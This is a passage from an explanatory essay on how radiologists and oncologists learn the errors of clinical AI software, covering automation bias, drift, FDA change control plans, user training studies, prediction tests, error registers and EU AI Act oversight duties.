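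Wang and colleagues measured contours and time, but not what the oncologists believed about the software or whether those beliefs changed in December 2024. A reviewer who had learned to check the intestine first, because the first version failed there most often, would now do better to start with the femur. Her review time would have fallen whether she realized this within weeks or still checks the intestine first, because she had less to correct.

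### Moving towards the output

An earlier comparison in the same study concerns a change in the users. The researchers ran the first version on scans from before May 2018 and compared its contours with those the oncologists had drawn by hand. They then compared the same version's contours with the final ones from the years when oncologists edited its drafts. The average overlap (Dice score) rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for organs, but only from 0.87 to 0.88 for the target area, which could have been chance.

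The software was the same in both periods, so the final contours had moved towards its output. Wang and colleagues conclude that the system may have guided the oncologists, and cite a similar rise in a study of breast radiotherapy.

Some of this movement is probably harmless. When two oncologists in the 21-case test contoured the same patient by hand, their organ contours overlapped by only 0.83 on average. Many borders have more than one acceptable position, so an oncologist editing a draft can leave an acceptable border in place even if she would have drawn it slightly differently. But automation bias would produce the same rise if she also left borders she would have drawn better. The small change for the target area suggests that oncologists were more willing to redraw the contour that matters most for treating the cancer.

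The results from the 21 cases are somewhat reassuring, since organ contours drawn with the first version's help overlapped with the reference contours by 0.90, compared with 0.85 for those drawn by hand. But the reference contours were the hospital's final treatment contours. If oncologists had made some of them by editing the software's drafts, the comparison would favour the assisted method. A blinded panel could settle this by judging hand-drawn and edited contours from the same patients.

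If an oncologist gradually starts accepting borders she used to redraw, she will make fewer corrections and may conclude that the software has improved. A department that monitors the software by counting edits would draw the same conclusion.

### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in the cases a system receives, or in how its output relates to the truth, while the software stays the same. Wang and colleagues mention it as a reason for updates, because developers train most models on patients from one period, but patients and procedures later change. Their study can't show how drift affects users, since the hospital kept the same CT protocol from 2018 to 2024.

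One of the failures they describe shows how a change in patients could raise the error rate. Most patients with rectal cancer lay face down for the scan, but some who were old or frail lay on their backs, and for them the software sometimes misplaced the target area and the bladder. Suppose it errs on 2% of patients lying face down and 30% of those on their backs. If 5% of patients lie on their backs, the overall error rate is 3.4%. If the hospital begins to treat more frail patients and that share rises to 25%, the overall error rate rises to 9%.

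A reviewer who keeps separate expectations for the two positions does not need to change them, because the software is as reliable as before in each. A reviewer who has a single opinion of the software now trusts it too much, and the error rate across all her cases will hardly show the change. If she has seen 34 errors in 1,000 cases and then sees 9 in the next 100, that rate rises only from 3.4% to 3.9%. Counting the last 100 cases alone would help her more, because at the old rate 9 or more errors would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

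Drift can also make the rule itself false. If the department replaces the X-ray machine that leaves a bright strip on the left of its films, marks on the left edge become as credible as any others. Radiologists who still ignore them will dismiss real findings, and without follow-up they may do so for a long time.

Users may also mistake drift for an update. In the invented month of 600 chest films, where 5% were abnormal, 68% of the marks were false. If the department takes on a screening clinic and only 1% of films are abnormal, 92% of the same software's marks will be false. A radiologist could reasonably suspect that the manufacturer had changed the software. She can rule this out only if she knows which version she is using and when it last changed.

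### What manufacturers have to tell users

Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, argues that clinicians need to know when a system's recommendations shift, how often it changes and what data drive the changes. He writes that when a system changes silently, trust "doesn't adapt—it erodes." His opinion paper gives no case of clinicians noticing an unannounced change, though trust would presumably erode if they did. In the invented example, the radiologist doesn't notice the change, and the harm arises because her trust stays the same.

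In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the changes it covers need no further application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

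The law lets the FDA decide what users must be told about these changes. According to the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA "may require" a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes plans as including labelling or certain notification requirements, which sounds firmer. It also notes that the FDA's guidance is nonbinding.

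FDA staff explained the labelling recommendations in a January webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). The labelling should say that the device has an authorised plan. After each change, the manufacturer should describe what it changed and how, summarise the device's current performance and the data behind it, and explain how it will inform users, for example through updated instructions or a version history.

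With these recommendations, the radiologist would have the date she needs to start a new tally, provided that the information reaches her and not only the department that buys the software. She might still not know which kinds of cases the system now gets wrong. A performance summary for the invented update could truthfully report that accuracy had risen from 90% to 95%, but she would learn more from one sentence about the ordinary cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

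The tests in a plan can have the same gap. In an example from the webinar, a plan lets the manufacturer of a cancer-imaging system retrain it to work faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. Both are averages, so they can hold steady while errors move from one kind of case to another. A manufacturer could add a limit on new errors to its plan and count them by running the old and new versions on the same test set.

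Smaller changes may attract less notice. The guidance covers only modifications that would need a new application. For others, it refers to quality rules under which manufacturers document the change in their own records. The FDA's wider guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, which addresses transparency, has been a draft since January 2025. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the agency's device centre plans to finalise it.

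Plans can also allow changes that the software makes automatically and changes that apply to only one site. FDA staff advise manufacturers to set boundaries on automatic updates. With local updates, two hospitals could use the same product but see different errors. A radiologist who works at both would need to learn the errors at each separately, and a colleague's warning about the system at one hospital might be wrong at the other.

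## How to teach and test a user's model

A radiologist who moves to a hospital with different software, or whose current software is updated, could need months to learn its errors from her cases. Colleagues or the manufacturer could shorten this by teaching her the errors they already know about. They would then need a way to test whether she had learned them.

### What clinicians want to know first

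*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) studied what doctors want to know about a diagnostic AI before they start using it. Cai and colleagues worked with 21 pathologists and drew up guidelines from the results, according to *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021). *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding that pathologists need to understand an AI's subjectivity and "medical personality" to treat it as a colleague. For example, a doctor who knows that a colleague calls every borderline sample suspicious will take that into account when reading the colleague's reports. She could do the same with software if she knew whether its developers had set it to mark every doubtful shadow or only clear ones.

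In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people a "human-AI card" before they used an AI. The card, partly inspired by *Hello AI*, lists the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training data and what its developers trained it to do. It also gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people working alone, and the AI's accuracy on particular groups of cases.

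One card described an AI that looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. It was 90% accurate on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 86% on images with none. These figures are hard to use because a person who cannot tell whether a blurred image contains a traffic light does not know which figure applies. A card for chest X-ray software would have the same problem if it warned only that the software misses small nodules. A warning about films from intensive care would be easier to follow, since the radiologist knows where a film comes from before she reads it.

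Everyone in the 2023 experiments saw a card, so the results can't show whether the card itself helped.

### Teaching with chosen examples

In a 2021 study, Mozannar and colleagues taught people with a small set of examples. They assumed that a person facing a new case recalls similar ones she was taught, and otherwise relies on what she believed before. Each example therefore also teaches her about similar cases. She may apply it to too few cases or too many, much as workers in the assembly-line game could over-fit or over-generalise their rules.

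A program chose the examples. For each past case, it worked out whether the person or the AI was likely to do better. It then found the example and neighbourhood that would prevent the most errors if the person learned the lesson, added that example to the set, and repeated the search. If the best decision is the same for every case in a neighbourhood, this method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest error reduction possible with a set of the same size. The guarantee applies only to people who generalise as the researchers assumed.

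To see whether they do, the researchers asked online workers questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers could answer each question themselves or leave it to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Each worker first practised on nine questions. After each one, the worker saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting questions that marked the limits of the neighbourhood, and ten words typical of it. The worker then wrote a rule about when to use the AI. During the test, workers could see their rules but not the AI's answers.

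Only 25 of the 50 workers wrote the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. With a simpler method that highlighted important words but left out the contrasting questions, 14 of 50 wrote the right rules.

Taught workers who wrote the right rules scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their final answers matched the correct ones, compared with 53.5 for the other taught workers. More careful workers may have both written better rules and answered better, so the rules alone may not explain the gap. The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, about the same as the 57.6 scored by an untaught group that could see the AI's answers.

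These results are discouraging for hospitals. The simulated AI's errors were much more regular than those of most clinical software, yet half the workers missed the pattern in an exercise designed to reveal it. A trainer who shows a newcomer a few false marks should therefore ask her to state the rule she has drawn from them. If she says "it marks anything round", the trainer can correct her before she applies the rule to a real nodule.

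### Teaching with written rules

Because so many workers had written the wrong rules, Mozannar and colleagues had a program write the rules instead in the 2023 study. For each past case, the program needs the correct answer, the AI's answer and a person's answer without the AI. It also needs data on whether people relied on the AI when they had it.

The program converts each case into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for regions, each with a centre and a radius, where a single instruction ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") would prevent the most errors. The gain from teaching a region *N* is

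gain = Σ (loss from people's present habit − loss from following the instruction),

summed over the cases in *N*. Suppose that radiologists make 30 errors on 100 films with ECG leads because they follow the software, and would make 6 if they ignored it. The gain from teaching them to ignore it there is 24. If they already ignored it on those films, the gain would be zero, and the program would choose another lesson. The method therefore looks for what users don't yet know, while colleagues may keep repeating the nipple rule to people who learned it long ago.

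The program also limits the size of each region and can require most of its cases to have the same best decision. A large language model then describes the region, using 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside. The first description is often too broad. For a region of empty highways at night, it mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the absence of cars. The program then found the image outside the region that best fitted the description, a busy city street at night, and the image inside the region that fitted it worst. The language model used both to write a new description. After two rounds, the description specified a clear and uncongested highway.

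In the lessons, people tried a case from each region, learned whether they and the AI were right, then read the rule and looked at other cases from that region. They repeated any lesson they got wrong. The researchers tested the lessons on tasks involving traffic lights and multiple-choice questions, and also tried showing the advice on screen during the task.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
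|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons or advice | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points but had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people needed less help with the questions because the AI was far more accurate than they were and its explanations often showed when it was unsure. On-screen advice had no clear benefit in either task.

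It is also unclear how much the written rules contributed to the gain on traffic lights. Another group practised on examples with feedback but read no rules, and reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than no lessons, but the 2.2-point gap between practice with rules and practice without them could easily be chance. A hospital that can't afford to collect readings with and without the software might get part of the benefit from a well-chosen set of practice films.

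### Warnings about particular cases

A developer can also write the descriptions by hand. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements of how often an AI was right on a certain type of case. They recommend keeping these statements simple and actionable, and limiting them to common or serious problems.

The researchers recruited 225 people to identify fake hotel reviews, types of land in satellite images, or species of bird. For each task, one group worked alone, another had help from a simulated AI, and a third had both the AI and the descriptions. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 cases in one harder set and 1 of 5 in another. The third group saw a description with each of the ten harder cases.

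On reviews and birds, people with the AI and descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, but on satellite images they were not. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people with only the AI in any task.

Warnings helped on the cases they covered when people could correct the error. The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only its answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that disadvantage. In the review task, people learned that the AI was usually wrong about reviews with many exclamation marks, but this didn't make them more accurate on those reviews. They could have been right 80% of the time by giving the opposite of the AI's answer, but evidently few worked this out. In the checking rule from the earlier section, a warning raises *p*, the expected chance of an error, but helps only if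 *d*, the chance of catching it, is high enough.

Cabrera and colleagues found that the warnings also affected cases without one, where people tended to rely on the AI more. This was reasonable in the experiment, where the AI was right on 95% of such cases. But a hospital's list of warnings would probably leave out errors that nobody had noticed, and a radiologist who trusted the AI more when there was no warning would be more likely to miss them.

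### Teaching limitations and inner workings

General warnings seem to have less effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 lay users in the United Kingdom to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

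Seeing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference. On some measures, learning about the limitation affected how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance. Compared with the group that saw no examples, the fifth group differed on three of six measures for trust in individual predictions and four of six for estimated accuracy. The two groups did not clearly differ in general trust once the researchers adjusted for people's prior inclination to trust AI.

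Participants' ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. But participants did not find out which lesions were melanomas, so they had little basis for correcting themselves. A radiologist who seldom hears the final diagnosis is in a similar position.

The set of 15 cases each person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust was calibrated, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But some of the 31% is probably a mathematical effect of the AI's accuracy varying between sets. Someone who rated everything at 70% would be well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another without noticing any difference in quality.

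Explaining how a system works can even coincide with worse checking of its output. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a job application letter with an AI assistant. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar error. Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The rest watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generated and filtered its suggestions.

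Those who saw the longer video understood the system better and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more errors for their length, and they accepted more faulty suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made these users trust it too much.

The evidence that the longer explanation did harm is not strong. A pilot with eight people found the opposite: 11% of the suggestions accepted after the longer explanation contained errors, compared with 22% after the shorter one. In the main experiment, 42% of the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this imbalance explained the result, but a check on 48 people could easily miss such an effect.

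Earlier research that Rismani and colleagues cite found that drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it. The two results may differ because a driver who knows how cruise control responds to traffic can work out when it will do something dangerous, but a writer who knows that a language model continues the last sentence still can't tell which suggestion will contain a spelling mistake.

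### A prediction test

A department could find out what its radiologists know about the software by asking them to predict its errors on past films. It would need a reliable diagnosis for each film, for instance from a biopsy, a later CT scan or a panel of readers. The original report is not enough, since the radiologist who wrote it may have missed the same findings as the software.

For each film, the radiologist first predicts, without seeing the software's output, whether the software will get it right. She then sees the output and says whether it is right. Her first answer depends mainly on her informal model of the software, while the second also draws on her ability to check an output against the film.

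The first question has precedents in the laboratory. In a 2021 study, Mozannar and colleagues hid the AI's answers during the test so people had to rely on what they had learned. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) also had some participants decide whether to delegate a prediction to an AI without seeing its answer, which they call a stricter test of trust.

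In an invented example, the department picks 100 films, 25 of each of four kinds. It compares the radiologist with a user who knows only that the software is right on 60% of the films and so predicts "right" for every film.

| Kind of film | Software right | Average-only user correct | Her first answers correct | Her second answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with nipple shadow or ECG lead | 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
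| Normal, nothing unusual | 24 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Nodule in the open lung | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Nodule behind the heart | 11 | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| All films | 60 | 60 | 75 | 92 |

Although she got 92 second answers right, her first answers beat those of the average-only user on just one kind of film, the one everybody in the department talks about. She didn't know that the software does badly behind the heart, and she caught some of its misses there only because she read the films carefully. On a busy day, she would have no particular reason to give that area a second look.

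The department would learn more by asking her for a percentage instead of "right" or "wrong". If she expects the software to be right on a share *q* of one kind of film, and it is right on a share *a*, her average squared error is

*a*(1 − *a*) + (*q* − *a*)².

The first part of the score is unavoidable for anyone who gives one figure for a whole kind of case. The second part measures how far that figure is from the truth. Suppose the radiologist expects the software to be right on 80% of all nodules. Behind the heart, where it is right 44% of the time, she scores 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38. A user who knows only the average expects 60% and scores 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.27. Lower scores are better, so on these films the radiologist's experience has left her worse informed than that user.

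If 90% of the outputs in the test were right, as they might be in a random sample of films, the average-only user would score 90, leaving little room for anyone to do better. The department therefore has to include extra errors and tell participants that it has done so. To choose the kinds of film, it could sort past errors by scanner, ward, patient position or part of the lung, or use a region-finding program like the one in the 2023 study. It shouldn't rely only on asking staff where the software fails, since that would test what they already discuss.

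Misses take the most work to collect. The example needs 19 of them, 5 in the open lung and 14 behind the heart. In the invented month described earlier, 3 of 516 unmarked films were abnormal. At that rate, someone would have to reread about 3,300 unmarked films to find 19 misses. It takes less work to start from patients who were later found to have a tumour and look back at their older films, but this leaves out tumours that nobody found.

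Twenty-five films per kind is also a small sample. If the software is right on 11 of 25, its true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 65%. The test can therefore reveal a large gap in a radiologist's knowledge but can't rank colleagues whose scores are close. A good score also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them calibrate their trust, but this alone did not improve their joint accuracy with the AI. They suggest that people may also need knowledge that complements the AI's, so they can be right where it is wrong.

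### Registers, feedback buttons and monitoring

A department that recorded the software's errors as they occurred would have material for both lessons and tests. An error register could list the film, the software version, the scanner, the kind of case, what the software did, and how the error was found. A feedback button beside the output would let a radiologist add an entry in a second or two, and the system could fill in the version and scanner automatically. The button would also help users like the consultant in Brisbane who knew of no way to report problems.

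A reporting button alone would record mostly the errors that people already notice. If the radiologist in the invented month reported half of the false positives, and nobody had yet found the misses, the register would contain about 28 false positives and no misses. Readers might then conclude that the software never misses anything.

The department can reduce this bias by logging every output as well as the errors, and by having a second reader check some unmarked films at random. Checking twenty such films a week would find about six misses a year, if the second reader recognised every miss. The log would also show how many cases of each kind the software had handled, information that colleagues' stories leave out. None of the experiments above tested a register or a button, so the argument for them is based on what clinicians can't see from their own work.

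Many hospitals are far from this kind of monitoring. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people in the United States and United Kingdom, most of them radiologists, radiation oncologists and researchers in radiology departments. An American radiologist said the tools had arrived one by one until people realised that "we have 5 tools and we're not really tracking quality for any of these." A British radiation oncologist said that setting up a tool took so much work that monitoring it became an afterthought.

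The interviewees also disagreed about whose job monitoring was. Some thought each department should do it, and others preferred a national body or an independent third party. One American radiologist's hospital lacked the resources to monitor its software, so it trusted vendors to report performance. Some hospitals ran new software in "shadow mode" first, collecting its results in the background, but interviewees pointed out that a good trial doesn't guarantee stable performance later. Volunteers or temporary staff, such as medical students and residents, did some of the monitoring, and they may leave before a slow change becomes visible.

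Ganesh and colleagues recruited people with an interest in governing AI, and all but one of the American participants worked at academic medical centres, which tend to adopt technology early. Monitoring is probably weaker at hospitals without such staff. Several interviewees wanted hospitals to share their findings, but said that worries about liability and reputation discouraged this. A hospital about to buy a tool may therefore have no way to learn about errors that another hospital has been correcting for years.

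### What European law asks of users

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected performance and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

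These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is meant for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices, so it should apply to most diagnostic imaging software.

Article 14 does not prescribe a way to show that a user understands a system's limitations. Results from a prediction test, broken down by kind of case, would be more convincing evidence than a list of staff who had attended a talk on how the software works, because the participants in *From Use to Oversight* who had the fuller explanation let more errors through. The results would be especially convincing if the test included films on which the software had missed something.
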